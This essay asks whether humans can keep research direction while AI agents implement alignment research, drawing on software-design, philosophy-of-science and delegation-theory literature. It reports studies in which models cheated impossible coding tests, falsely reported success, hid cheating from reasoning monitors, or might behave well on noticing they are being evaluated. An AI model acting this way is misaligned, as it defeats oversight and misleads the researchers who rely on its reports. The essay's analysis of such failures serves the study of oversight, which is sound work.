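# Whether a line between research direction and implementation can be drawn

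## The division of labor and the two views of it

Alignment research studies how to make AI systems behave as people intend. In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), describes the aim as getting an AI to "try to do the right thing" by human standards. Much of the work is experimental. Researchers train a language model in a particular way, test it in situations where it might lie, flatter or cheat, and measure what it does. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025) cites, for example, an experiment in which Baker and colleagues trained a model against showing bad intentions in its written reasoning. The training hid the model's cheating but did not remove it.

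An AI agent can now do a good part of this work. An agent is an AI model that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a code editor and a terminal. It can write the training script, collect the data, start the runs, read the trained model's answers and draft a report. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), agents built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 worked on ten known failures, including deception, one at a time. They found training methods that significantly reduced the failures, and the gains carried over to a benchmark withheld from the agents and to models up to 4.7 times as large. This is an example of automated alignment research, which is research on making AI systems behave as intended, done largely by AI agents.

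Many plans for automating research divide the work between humans and AI agents. Humans keep the direction, deciding which questions to study in a research program, which results to pursue and when to stop. Agents take over the implementation, making the decisions that arise while studying a chosen question, such as which data, code and settings to use and how to handle odd results. A research program is a series of projects in which the results of one shape the choice of the next, so people disagree about whether the split can hold.

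### Plans that divide the work

In 2022 Jan Leike, then on OpenAI's alignment team, proposed that the field aim for a "minimal viable product" for alignment rather than a full solution. This would be an AI system just capable and aligned enough to speed up research on aligning its successors. Leike pointed out that the field had more promising ideas than people to pursue them, so automation would let a laboratory turn computing power into progress. Leike also thought that judging an idea is often easier than having it. A researcher may recognize the best of a hundred proposals without being able to come up with it, and in the plan humans would largely do this judging. A year later OpenAI built a team around the idea. In the AXRP podcast episode *24 - Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), Leike discussed the team's plan. Within four years, the team would build a trustworthy human-level alignment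 researcher and use it to solve the rest of the problem.

Carlsmith adopted Leike's term but made it more demanding, using it for AI labor that safely performs all the cognitive tasks of alignment research at or above the level of top human experts. Those tasks include choosing the questions, but humans could still have a role. Carlsmith distinguishes this kind of automation from "hand-off", the point at which humans no longer play a meaningful part in keeping the research safe and sound. Before hand-off, a fully automated process could run ahead while humans evaluate the work as it appears and step in only when they find a problem. Humans would then keep formal authority, the right to decide. Whether they also had real authority, meaning effective control over what is decided, would depend on how much they noticed.

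OpenAI has drawn the line more plainly. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced in October 2025 that the company was on course for an intern-level research assistant by September 2026 and a full AI researcher by 2028, as Rebecca Bellan (2025) reported in *Sam Altman says OpenAI will have a 'legitimate AI researcher' by 2028*. On September 6, the company reported in *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) that it had reached the first goal. It uses "intern" to mean a system that can handle "well-defined research tasks under human direction", including some that would take a skilled person several days. People still set the priorities, choose which ideas and results to pursue, and make the final decisions about scaling up, pausing or releasing a system. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* (2026) describes the arrangement as a "parallel execution layer around human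 researchers".

By mid-August, OpenAI's research organization was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. But over the preceding six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the agents' successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours. OpenAI published a second report, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), on November 18. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software engineering* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents now finish 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own and fail about three quarters of complex coding tasks for inference, the running of a trained model.

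People are left to direct research partly because agents are thought to be worse at it. *Atria Dawn* (2026), a paper on AI agents, says that a finished experiment does not by itself reveal what to investigate next. Somebody has to judge whether the result calls for a better method, a second look at an assumption or a different question. David Demitri Africa (2026), in *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?*, argues that carrying out a specified experiment is fast becoming automatic, but that for at least 18 months people will still be the ones who turn vague worries into precise questions and decide which questions matter. Another motive is control. Pachocki says the core challenge is to automate AI research in a way that "keeps people a part of the continued improvement process". The present split may not last, however. Jeremy Kahn (2026) writes in *OpenAI details how AI is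 accelerating its own work* that the system planned for 2028 could set its own research questions, although OpenAI says it would work under human supervision.

### One instruction and eight open choices

Suppose a senior researcher, the person responsible for a research program, asks an agent to test whether training on honest answers makes a model less deceptive. They might word the request the same way for a junior researcher (a student, postdoc, technician or new employee who carries out projects under a senior one). Using an agent in place of a junior researcher is realistic. Noam Brown, a senior researcher at OpenAI, told The Information in July 2026 that GPT-5.6 would be preferable to a human research intern for most tasks.

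The request is clear, and a human chose the question. It still leaves at least eight things open:

1. The model. A small one allows many experiments in a day. A large one is closer to the systems that people worry about.
2. The source of the training data. Human writers could supply the honest answers, or another AI model could, in which case its habits may come along with them.
3. The wording of the test prompts. Some prompts simply ask for a fact. Others give the model a reason to conceal something, such as a mistake in its own work.
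4. The number of repeat runs. Three are cheap but can miss a small effect that thirty would reveal.
5. When to stop: as soon as the difference looks clear, or after a number of runs fixed at the start.
6. What to do with odd transcripts. If the model refuses to answer, or says something false that could be plain ignorance, the agent can count the case as deception, count it as honest or drop it.
7. Which follow-up to run after a null result, meaning one that shows no difference. Trying more data, a larger model or a new set of prompts amounts to three different guesses about what went wrong.
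8. What the summary leaves out. The senior researcher may read nothing else.

Each of these eight decisions is a judgment call with more than one defensible answer. Even with only two answers each, there are 256 ways to carry out the request. The seventh, picking a follow-up, is close to deciding which results the program pursues, which is a matter of research direction. Still, most researchers would expect a competent assistant to try something sensible before coming back with nothing.

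### The first view: implementation is low-stakes and reviewable

Those who think the line holds can accept that there are 256 versions and still deny that the differences matter much. If training on honest answers has a large effect on deception, the effect should appear with either source of data and under most reasonable wordings of the prompts. An effect that appears under only one wording was probably too fragile to build on, and a second experiment will soon show this.

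The choices are also easy to undo. The code, data and transcripts remain on disk, so a senior researcher who dislikes the treatment of the odd cases can have them recounted in an afternoon. Alignment research may be better placed than most sciences in this respect. Carlsmith notes that its experimenters have unusually strong access to both the behavior and the internal workings of models, and that they can test hypotheses at computer speed. Carlsmith therefore expects experimental alignment work to be about as checkable as physics or biology, and much more checkable than work that people can assess only by thinking about it. Some of it is even easier to check. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, the researchers fixed the benchmarks beforehand, so nobody had to rely on an agent's opinion that a method had worked.

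Errors that review misses should mostly cancel out over many projects, since an agent that picks lenient prompts in one may pick harsh ones in the next. If one choice turns out to matter a great deal, the senior researcher can specify it in the next request. On this view, the line between direction and implementation does not need to be in the right place from the start, because people can move it as they learn. A senior researcher who insisted on settling all eight choices in every project would have little time left for direction. Africa concludes from the falling cost of execution that money should go to people with good judgment about what to study, since each of them can now get far more done.

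### The second view: implementation steers the program

The opposing case is that the agent's choices shape what the senior researcher sees. Suppose that the agent takes a small model, asks it plain factual questions, drops the odd-looking transcripts and stops after three runs. It finds no difference and reports this in a summary that does not mention the dropped transcripts. The senior researcher concludes that honesty training is not worth pursuing and moves the program to something else, perhaps to methods for catching lies after the fact. Now suppose that the agent takes a large model, gives it reasons to conceal things and counts evasive answers as deception. Deception falls by a third, and the senior researcher spends the next year on honesty training. The agent followed the same request both times and made only defensible choices, but those choices led the senior researcher to decide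 on a different direction for the program in each case.

Checking the work may not help much, because review is good at finding mistakes and there may be none. A reviewer who considers the choices one at a time will approve each of them. In practice, a choice can be reversed only if someone suspects it needs to be, and people seldom go back to the transcripts after a null result.

Proponents of the second view most dispute the first view's claim that errors cancel. Errors cancel if they are independent, but an agent may have a lean, meaning that it consistently prefers one defensible option over another, such as the cheaper run or the tidier result. The lean then biases every project in the same direction, and a laboratory that runs hundreds of copies of one model has the same lean in all of them. This leads to drift, a growing gap between the program intended and the program carried out,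 even if the agent has no bad intent.

There may also be no fundamental difference between the two types of decision. One of the tasks Africa assigns to humans is defining deceptive alignment (roughly, a model merely pretending to share its makers' aims) precisely enough to be confident that a test measures the right thing. But in the example the agent writes the test prompts, and in doing so settles part of what "deceptive" means. The UK AI Security Institute's *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) similarly argues that tasks that look well defined contain many judgment calls about details. The stakes may also be unusually high. Carlsmith, who is on the whole hopeful about checking experimental work, warns that a laboratory that misses a critical flaw in its case that a system is safe might not get to try again.

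The two sides disagree about how much results vary across defensible choices, whether an agent's choices lean the same way from project to project, and whether the person in charge would notice. They can still agree about every individual experiment.

### What each kind of evidence can show

Arguments can show what each view has to assume, for instance that a reviewer sees the choices at all, but not how often that assumption is true. A formal model attaches quantities to the assumptions. Given the size of a bias and the share of choices a reviewer catches, one can calculate how far a program drifts over fifty projects, though the result is only as accurate as those inputs.

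Human laboratories have long divided work in a similar way, with students and postdocs in the role that the plans give to agents. Observing and interviewing their members can show who actually decides what to do with an odd result and whether the head of the laboratory hears of it. The comparison is imperfect because two students are less alike than two copies of one model, and a student who disagrees with the plan can complain about it informally. Contribution records, the statements in published papers about who designed a study and who performed it, cover far more laboratories, though in far less detail. They can show how often the people who design a study also carry it out. But authors fill them in afterwards, under broad headings that don't record decisions such as dropping nine transcripts.

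Project histories can show that a small decision during implementation once changed the course of a program. They are poor evidence of how often this happens, because people rarely write about small decisions that changed nothing. Controlled experiments are better for isolating a cause, since researchers can give the same request to agents that differ only in their leanings and compare the results. But an experiment lasting hours or weeks may be too short to show drift, which is supposed to build up over a program.

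Records of work with AI agents are the closest evidence to the case in dispute. OpenAI sorted its agents' output into six phases of research, from "Decide" to "Communicate", using a scheme from the research group Epoch AI. Very little of the text that the agents produced was high-level planning. This fits the claim that people still set the direction. It also fits the second view, because a decision to drop nine transcripts takes up a single line, which the scheme would probably classify as analysis.

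Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, studied over half a million messages that 1,819 academic scientists sent to ChatGPT. When these scientists were exploring research directions, they often asked the AI to propose what to investigate, so some of the direction in ordinary science has already moved to AI. They asked for clarification, checking or revision after about a third of their requests. They may have checked some of the remaining output elsewhere, and some of it may have contained no judgment call worth checking, but somebody would have to read the work itself to find out.

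## Arguments about whether the two can be separated

Plans that leave research direction to people and implementation to AI agents assume that someone can decide what a thing should do without also deciding how to make it. Software engineers argued about this assumption in the 1970s and 1980s. Since the 1950s, philosophers of science have argued about a similar division between scientists, who supply evidence, and the people who act on it. Neither debate was about AI agents, but together they cover most of the arguments now available about whether direction can be separated from implementation.

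### Why complex systems come in parts

In *The Architecture of Complexity*, Simon (1962) made the most general case for a line. Complex systems as different as cells and business firms tend to consist of subsystems, which consist of smaller subsystems. Simon argued that this is because such systems are easier to build. In his parable, two watchmakers, Hora and Tempus, assemble watches of 1,000 parts while customers keep phoning them. Whenever Tempus puts down an unfinished watch, it falls to pieces. Hora builds stable units of about ten parts and joins these into larger ones, so when the phone rings he loses only the unit he is working on. If the chance of an interruption is one in a hundred for each part added, Hora finishes about nine in ten of the units he starts, while Tempus finishes about 44 of every million watches he starts. Simon estimated that Tempus would take about four thousand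 times as long per watch.

Dividing a research program into parts helps for the same reason, since a senior researcher can put a finished experiment aside and return to it later. But parts that people can build separately may still affect one another. Simon also illustrated this, using a building with perfectly insulated outer walls, well-insulated walls between rooms, and thin partitions that split each room into cubicles. Heat flows quickly between cubicles that share a partition and slowly through the walls between rooms. If the temperatures start out uneven, each room settles at its own temperature within several hours, but the whole building takes several days to reach almost the same temperature.

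Simon called a system "nearly decomposable" if each part behaves almost independently of the others in the short run and depends only on their aggregate behavior in the long run. In a building, for example, one thermometer per room is enough to predict how temperatures will change over the long run.

This result can be used to support both views of research. Within a single project, the agent's choices may barely affect the direction of the program, as the first view holds. Over many projects, the average effect of those choices does reach the program, so its direction slowly drifts unless the agent's errors cancel out. Simon's argument therefore shows that direction and implementation can stay separate for a while. How long depends on ε, and the argument doesn't establish that ε is small for research.

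Simon thought near-decomposability was common in nature but acknowledged that it is a strong property that very few conceivable systems have. A later commentary, also called *The architecture of complexity*, identifies the weak point as the connections that cut across the hierarchy, which Simon hoped would matter less than the rest. Simon also wrote that the formal hierarchy in a real organization "exists only on paper", because people also deal with one another outside the lines of authority.

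Another of Simon's examples, a safe with ten dials of a hundred settings each, shows what a reviewer of an agent's work would need. A burglar who tries combinations blindly will need about fifty billion billion attempts on average. If the lock is faulty and each dial clicks at its correct setting, the burglar can set the dials one at a time and will need only about five hundred. Reviewing an agent's choices one at a time makes sense if each choice similarly gives its own sign of whether it was right. Some do. For example, a training script with a serious bug usually crashes. A lenient test prompt gives no such sign, and whether it was a good choice may depend on which model the agent was testing.

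Ten years after Simon, Parnas's *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules* (1972) examined how a computer program should be divided into parts. Its example is a small indexing program that reads lines of text and prints every "circular shift" of every line in alphabetical order. Circular shifts are made by repeatedly moving the first word of a line to the end, so "Testing honest models" would also appear as "honest models testing" and "models testing honest".

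Most programmers would give each step of the processing its own module, meaning a piece of work that a manager can assign to one person or team. Separate modules would read, shift, sort and print the lines. Parnas proposed a different division, in which each module hides one design decision from the others. For example, only one module depends on how the computer stores the lines. The others call it to get a particular character, such as the third character of the second word in line five.

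Both versions work, and after assembly they could even be the same program, but they differ in how much code has to change when somebody changes a decision. If packing four characters into each unit of memory turns out to be a bad idea, every module in the first version has to change, because they all read the stored lines directly, while only the storage module has to change in the second.

Parnas concluded that the order of steps is a poor guide to dividing work. Yet plans for automated research usually follow that order: a person picks a question, an agent carries out the study, and a person reads the result. By Parnas's criterion, the boundary would depend on what information the rest of the research program needs. The agent would not have to report the batch size (the number of examples a model processes in each training step), but it probably would have to report the source of the training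 data, because later projects that build on the trained model would inherit any habits it learned from that data.

Hiding decisions works for code because an interface can define what counts as a right answer. Whether the third character is an "n", for example, doesn't depend on how the module stores it. The meaning of an experimental result usually does depend on how the experiment was done. If an agent reports "no difference in deception", the senior researcher can't interpret that without knowing whether the agent asked the model plain factual questions or gave it reasons to lie. Parnas's argument therefore supports delegation best where people have chosen the measure in advance, as they did for the Claude agents that worked on ten known failures against set benchmarks.

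### The package router

Parnas's method requires somebody to state what each module should do before others build it. Swartout and Balzer (1982), in *On the Inevitable Intertwining of Specification and Implementation*, argued that nobody can complete such a statement for a whole system before implementation begins. Their example is a machine that sorts packages into bins. A package enters at the top, where a reader scans its destination, and then slides down a branching network of pipes. Each fork has a two-position switch, which a controller has to set before the package arrives.

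The natural specification is that every package should reach the bin it is addressed to, regardless of how it gets there. Once the builders have chosen pipes and gravity, however, packages slide at different and unpredictable speeds, so one can catch up with another. The controller cannot move a switch while a package is inside it, so if two packages arrive close together and need different branches, the second goes the wrong way.

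The machine can't meet its specification, so the builders have to change it. The new specification allows some packages to go astray. It requires that a stray package not misdirect others, and that the machine report both the bin the package reached and the correct one. Nobody would have written these clauses at the start, because misrouted packages only became a problem through the choice of pipes and switches.

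Implementation can also suggest improvements. The entry station briefly delays each package to keep it apart from the one before. But when two packages in a row are going to the same bin, no switch has to move between them, so the station can release the second at once. This rule makes the machine faster, but it would have made no sense to a customer who didn't know about the delay.

Swartout and Balzer concluded that a specification is the part of a design that people have already fixed, that implementation is the part still to come, and that every specification implements some broader one. For example, the request to test honesty training is one way of carrying out a broader aim, such as finding methods that make models honest, so whoever chose it was deciding how to implement that aim.

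The example refutes the idea that people can finish the specification and then hand it over, but it does not show that the builder should revise it. An engineer who finds that packages bunch up can go back to the customer and ask how many strays are acceptable. An agent that finds a large model refusing most of the test prompts can ask the senior researcher what to do. The line then still holds as a rule about who decides, although the work is no longer split into two separate stages. For this to work, the agent has to recognize when a question is someone else's to decide.

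### A separation reconstructed afterwards

Parnas and Clements (1986), in *A Rational Design Process*, granted most of this but still defended the separation. They wrote that no software project has ever proceeded in an orderly way from requirements to code. The people who commission a system don't know exactly what they want. Many details emerge only during building, and some of them invalidate the design. Designers also bring favorite ideas and sometimes take on a project to try one out, which is close to what a lean would be in an agent.

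Parnas and Clements advised teams to fake the ideal process by writing the documents they would have written if they had worked in the ideal order, and correcting them whenever they learn something. Mathematicians do much the same. The proof they publish is usually very different from the first one they found, and readers don't mind, since they want to know why the theorem is true. Parnas and Clements could also point to a requirements document from one of their own demonstrations, which testers still used to choose their tests years after the software entered service.

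A requirements document also keeps programmers from "making requirements decisions accidentally while designing the program". In the same way, a person who writes down what "deceptive" means before an AI agent drafts its test prompts keeps the agent from making that decision.

The argument only partly applies to research. Software works or fails regardless of the order in which its designers had their ideas, but the strength of experimental evidence can depend on whether decisions were made before or after seeing the results. An agent that keeps checking its results and stops when the difference looks clear will get more false positives than one that fixes the number of runs beforehand. If the first agent stops after seven runs and then reports that it had planned exactly seven, the report overstates the evidence.

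Parnas and Clements had a partial remedy. They also recorded every alternative they considered and rejected, with the reasons. A senior researcher may find this record more useful than the tidy account, since it is in effect a list of judgment calls. However, it cannot include alternatives that never occurred to the agent.

One could look for gaps in the written record by having somebody else repeat the work from it. *AfterVibe* (2026) describes such a procedure for software. A coding agent tries to reproduce an existing code change from a specification alone. If it fails, a model works out what was ambiguous and rewrites the specification. A laboratory could treat its research reports in the same way, preferably using a different model or a person to repeat the work. A second copy of the same model might fill a gap just as the first did, and the matching result would hide the gap.

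Careful specification may also help because it makes people think a problem through twice. Berry and Wing (1984) suggested this to explain why writing a specification first and building a prototype first both produce good software. If they are right, a laboratory could get much of the benefit by treating an agent's first attempt as a draft and rewriting the request after reading it. The senior researcher would learn what the request had left open, but the laboratory would have to run many experiments twice.

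### The parallel dispute about evidence

In the philosophical debate, the scientist says how things are and an official or the public decides what to do about it. Many scientists and philosophers have held that moral and political values belong only to the second job. Richard Rudner (1953) attacked this ideal in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, with an argument in four steps:

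1. Scientists, as part of their work, accept and reject hypotheses.
2. Evidence never establishes a hypothesis with complete certainty.
3. A scientist who accepts a hypothesis has therefore decided that the evidence is strong enough.
4. How strong it should be depends on how serious a mistake would be.

Declaring a drug free of lethal amounts of a toxic ingredient should require better evidence than declaring a batch of belt buckles free of defects. Deciding how much evidence is enough is a value judgment, and on Rudner's account the scientist cannot avoid making it. Philosophers use the term "inductive risk" for the risk of being wrong when accepting or rejecting a hypothesis on incomplete evidence. An agent that reports "honesty training works" takes this risk on the senior researcher's behalf. It has decided how much evidence is enough, perhaps without knowing whether the result will lead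 to another small experiment or to a change in how a company trains its main model.

In *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (1956), Richard Jeffrey replied that the first step is false, because scientists need not accept or reject hypotheses. They can report how probable a hypothesis is and leave the decision to whoever has to act. Jeffrey thought they could not sensibly do more, because different people will use the same hypothesis for different purposes. A batch of polio vaccine might be safe enough for animals but not for children, so no single verdict would suit both uses.

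Rudner anticipated this reply. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 80% must accept that 80% is the right figure, which is itself a hypothesis. A follower of Jeffrey can answer that being 80% confident in something is different from accepting a second claim about one's own confidence. Whoever is right, Jeffrey's proposal is good advice for agents, because reporting an estimate with its uncertainty, rather than only a yes or no, lets the senior researcher set the threshold for acceptance.

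It only helps, though, if earlier decisions haven't already shaped the data the scientist receives. Heather Douglas (2000) argued in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* that they have. In one of Douglas's cases, a 1970s study, researchers fed rats dioxin, a toxic industrial by-product, for two years. Pathologists examined slides of the rats' livers for tumors. Others re-examined the slides in 1980 for the US Environmental Protection Agency, and a panel did so again in 1990 for the paper industry, whose mills released dioxin. The three examinations produced different counts from the same slides, and the industry's panel found the fewest tumors.

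Some slides were borderline, and even an honest pathologist needs a policy for classifying them. Calling them malignant when in doubt will overstate the danger and may lead to needless regulation, while calling them benign will understate it and may leave people exposed. The pathologist chooses between these policies before anybody calculates a probability, so a statistician who then follows Jeffrey's advice exactly will be working from numbers that already reflect that choice.

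How an agent classifies odd transcripts can change the result of an alignment experiment. Suppose that an agent gives a model 200 prompts before honesty training and 200 afterwards. Before training, 40 answers are clearly deceptive and 10 are refusals or other odd cases. After training, 28 are clearly deceptive and 22 are odd. If the agent counts the odd answers as honest, deception falls from 20% to 14%. If it drops them, deception falls from about 21% to 16%. If it counts them as deceptive, the rate is 25% both times, and the training appears to have done nothing. Counting them as deceptive could be reasonable, since the training may have taught the model to be evasive instead of honest.

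The parallel isn't exact, because Rudner and Douglas were concerned with moral values, and an agent that drops odd transcripts may just be following a habit from its training data. But dropping them still trades one kind of error for another, and the senior researcher might have made a different tradeoff.

Gregor Betz defended the old division in *In Defence of the Value Free Ideal* (2013). Betz agreed that scientists constantly face choices of this sort but denied that they have to settle them. They can hedge a claim, weakening it until it is beyond reasonable doubt, by giving a range instead of one figure or by stating what follows under each assumption. Betz's example was climate science, where the UN's climate panel has rules for expressing uncertainty. A pathologist who hedged would report the tumor counts under both policies. An agent that hedged would report that honesty training reduced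 clear deception by 30%, but that there was no reduction if evasive answers count as deceptive.

That report is true regardless of one's view of evasive answers. It also returns a question of direction, what should count as deception, to the person who is supposed to answer such questions. Betz's argument succeeds for choices that the agent notices and can easily vary, and it gives the first view a workable rule for them.

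Hedging fails for choices that the agent makes without noticing, because nobody hedges against an alternative they have not thought of. A complete hedge is also impractical, because it would have to cover all 256 versions of the experiment. Most of those would need new training runs, and no senior researcher would read the result. So the agent has to select which uncertainties to mention, and it is again deciding what the senior researcher will see.

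### Crisp tasks that contain judgment calls

*Automated alignment is harder than you think*, by Aleksandr Bowkis and colleagues, makes an argument that, unlike the previous ones, depends on something specific to alignment. It places research tasks on a spectrum from crisp to fuzzy. A crisp task, such as proving a theorem or writing the code for an experiment, has clear criteria for success, and experts agree on whether an answer meets them. A fuzzy task, such as working out what a paper implies, lacks clear criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree about the answer.

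Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to supervise. For example, people can tell whether a picture contains a bus even if they can't define one. Other fuzzy tasks are hard to supervise because human judgment about the answer is systematically wrong. The paper's historical example is nineteenth-century physicists' belief in the luminiferous ether, a medium that was supposed to carry light.

In the early stage of automation that Bowkis and colleagues describe, humans set the targets and broad directions, and agents take on tasks that seem well defined. The paper's example is automated red teaming, in which an agent tries to provoke bad behavior from a model to find its weaknesses. But the agent decides which behaviors to look for, how to build the test environment, how to interpret what the model did, and how to present the findings.

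These decisions affect larger ones. Eventually somebody has to estimate how likely the next AI system is to be "scheming", which in the paper means covertly pursuing a hidden goal. That person must judge whether each experiment was valid and how independent the experiments are of each other. Ten papers that all suggest a system is safe are worth little more than one if they rest on the same mistaken assumption about how models work. Agents that share weights and training data are likely to share assumptions, and the person combining the papers may see no sign of it.

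In most sciences, later work would eventually expose a mistaken estimate. Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment research cannot count on this, since a laboratory may release a dangerous system based on the estimate before anyone finds the mistake. Even if the files are still on disk, checking them after the release would be too late to prevent it.

The argument shows that tasks can look crisp and still contain judgment calls that can affect conclusions about safety, but it doesn't show how often this happens. The paper's evidence of errors in current systems is instead about plain misconduct. Given impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples. A reviewer who discovers such behavior can call it wrong, and the authors say that many such errors are still fairly easy to catch. They accept that human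 researchers also make systematic errors, but claim that an agent's will be harder to find, in part because training on human approval removes the mistakes that reviewers notice and leaves the rest.

A footnote in the paper raises a problem for both views by listing "steering a body of research" among the tasks that are hard to supervise. Steering includes judging whether particular directions are worth pursuing and whether the work as a whole is broad enough. Plans that divide the work tend to assume that direction is safe if humans do it. If Bowkis and colleagues are right, people can steer badly for a long time without getting a clear signal, whoever does the experiments. Drift would also be hard to notice, because that requires comparing the program with the one that should have taken place. This doesn't favor handing direction over to agents either, since the people training them would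 have no reliable way to tell good steering from bad.

### Four tests for the line

Anyone who still wants to draw a line needs a way to tell which side a decision falls on. The arguments above suggest four tests. Two of the eight open choices show how the tests differ: how many times to repeat each run, and what to do with the odd transcripts.

The simplest test goes by the stage of work. Whatever comes before the choice of question, or after the result, is direction, and everything in between is implementation. Under this test, both choices go to the agent. The test is easy to apply in advance, which is probably why most plans use it, but it divides work by order of processing, which Parnas warned against. It can also put the same decision on both sides of the line. When three runs have shown nothing, deciding to do 27 more is a decision about repeat runs, which is implementation, but it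 is also a decision not to give up on the question yet, which is direction.

The next test is whether somebody can easily undo the choice. The choice about the odd transcripts passes, because a recount is quick. The number of repeat runs is a less clear case. Going from three runs to thirty takes an additional nine times the computing of the original experiment, which is trivial for a small model and may be prohibitive for a large one. The answer also depends on timing. A year after the report, a recount is still quick, but it can't recover the year the program has spent on something else because of the original count. A laboratory that uses this test therefore has to say when the choice would be undone.

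A third possibility is to ask whether competent people would choose differently. *IdeaAMBIG* (2026), a benchmark for written research ideas, uses a version of this test. Annotators ask whether two competent implementers could follow the description and produce materially different versions of the core method, with nothing to show which one the author meant. If so, the idea is not ready to implement. Differences in ordinary engineering choices, such as random seeds, conventional batch sizes and file paths, generally don't count.

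Under this test, the agent can choose the number of runs within a limit, because most researchers would agree that more runs are better and would disagree mainly about the budget. The agent should ask whether an evasive answer counts as deceptive, because researchers would disagree about that for reasons related to the study's purpose.

The test fails when people wrongly agree that a choice is unimportant. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an agent that names a file "scheming_test.py". The model being evaluated might see the name, realize that it is being evaluated and behave well for that reason. A file name is the sort of detail that *IdeaAMBIG* tells its annotators to ignore. Asking several copies of one model instead of several people would weaken the test further.

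The last test is whether the choice changes what the researchers study next. This test comes closest to what the two views disagree about, and both choices can fail it by changing the next study. The three ways of counting odd transcripts gave a fall of 30%, a fall of about a quarter and no fall, and a senior researcher would be unlikely to plan the same next project after each result.

Whether the number of repeat runs is a matter of direction or implementation depends on the size of the effect, which nobody knows beforehand. Suppose that honesty training lowers deception by 5 percentage points and that results vary from run to run with a standard deviation of 6 points. With three runs per condition, the standard error of the difference is 6 × √(2/3), or about 4.9 points. The effect is then barely larger than the noise, and the senior researcher may well drop the idea. With thirty runs per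 condition, the standard error is about 1.5 points and the effect is clear. The number of runs is a matter of direction here because it can determine whether the research continues. If the training lowered deception by 20 points, three runs would be enough to show it, and the choice would be a matter of implementation that affected only the cost.

A lab can still apply the last test after the fact, by changing a choice and checking whether the conclusion still holds. For the odd transcripts, this takes so little work that an agent could do it every time. For choices that require new training runs, someone has to pick the few worth varying before knowing which ones matter.

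## Models of delegation and of accumulated small choices

A senior researcher can hold formal authority over every choice but have time to check only a few. In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, the economists Aghion and Tirole (1997) modeled how much real authority comes with formal authority. They wrote mostly about companies, but their examples include thesis advisers and their students.

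### Who decides when the senior can always say no

In the model, a senior and a junior can carry out one of several projects, or none. The projects look alike at first, and some are bad enough that neither person would pick one at random. Both then investigate, and each learns either what every project is worth or nothing. The senior succeeds with probability E and the junior with probability e. Each can raise their own probability by working harder, but the extra work is a burden to them.

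The senior and the junior may also want different things. The senior's favorite project is worth B to the senior, while the junior's favorite is worth αB to the senior on average, where α is above 0 and at most 1. α measures how closely the junior's interests match the senior's.

An informed senior picks their own favorite, whatever the junior proposes. An uninformed senior approves the junior's proposal, because αB is better than nothing and choosing without information could be much worse. The junior therefore has real authority when only the junior is informed, which happens with probability (1 − E)e.

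If a senior understands the options in one case out of ten (E = 0.1) and an AI agent understands them in eight out of ten (e = 0.8), the agent has real authority with probability 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. The senior decides with probability 0.1, and in the remaining 18% of cases neither knows enough, so nothing goes ahead. The agent has in effect chosen about 88% of the projects that go ahead, although the senior had the right to reject every one.

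It can still make sense for the senior to hand most of the real authority to an agent that often picks the wrong project. The senior's expected payoff is EB + (1 − E)eαB, less the cost of investigating. With α = 0.9, this is 0.748B before costs. With α = 0.5, it is 0.46B, still far more than the 0.1B the senior could expect when working alone.

Supervision also becomes less worthwhile as the agent improves. The senior gains (1 − αe)B by becoming informed, since the agent would have delivered αeB anyway. With α = 0.9, doubling e from 0.4 to 0.8 cuts this gain from 0.64B to 0.28B. The senior then has reason to look less often, which adds to the real authority the agent gained from its own competence.

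Supervising more projects lowers E too. In Aghion and Tirole's model, the burden on the senior depends on total effort across all juniors, so each extra project makes it harder to look into the others. If a senior can manage E = 0.5 on each of two projects, the same total effort gives 0.1 on each of ten and 0.05 on each of twenty. With e = 0.8, the probability that the junior decides rises from 0.4 to 0.72 and then 0.76. AI agents make it easy to start many projects, but people still need time to read what the agents produce. Urgency has a similar effect. If the senior can investigate only by delaying a project that will soon be out of date, the senior may do best to take a quick look or none at all.

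### Why give the decision away

The senior could also hand over formal authority, so that an informed junior decides without being overruled. With E and e unchanged, this always lowers the senior's expected benefit by Ee(1 − α)B, because the right to overrule matters only when both are informed and they disagree. In the example with α = 0.9, the loss is only 0.008B.

Delegation can benefit the senior because a junior who expects to be overruled has less reason to investigate. If handing over the decision raises e from 0.8 to 0.85, the senior's payoff rises from 0.748B to at least 0.765B, even if the senior stops investigating. With α = 0.5, the same change lowers the senior's payoff before costs from 0.46B to 0.44B.

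By the same reasoning, Aghion and Tirole found that the best-run organization in their model always gives its senior people somewhat too many juniors to supervise, because a senior who is too busy to interfere leaves the juniors free to use their initiative. In a footnote, they consider having the senior play golf instead, but a promise to keep doing so would not be credible.

These arguments are about motivation, so they apply poorly to AI agents. An agent's effort depends mainly on its training and computing budget, and there is little reason to expect it to investigate less because someone has overruled it before. A laboratory therefore loses little by keeping the right to overrule its agents, but it may also gain little if senior staff rarely check the agents' work.

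In the model, a junior under a senior's authority gains from helping the senior become informed only if β, the share of the junior's benefit that remains when the senior chooses, is larger than e. At e = 0.8, a junior whose β is 0.7 does better by keeping quiet. An AI agent can cause a similar problem even without interests of its own, because it still selects what goes into the summary. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) applies the theory to AI and argues that a system that proposes the options and frames the tradeoffs can acquire real authority while managers still sign off on decisions.

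A senior can respond by limiting the options. In a family of models that *Delegated Search Approximates Efficient Search* (2018) reviews, the senior names the eligible options beforehand and the junior picks the one it prefers. This is close to the split between direction and implementation. It limits how bad any single choice can be, but the junior's choices can still all be biased in the same direction. Another response, which *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty* (2026) proposes, is to adjust the junior's authority as evidence about it comes in. That requires knowing whether the junior's past choices were good, which a senior does not know after approving them without the information to judge them.

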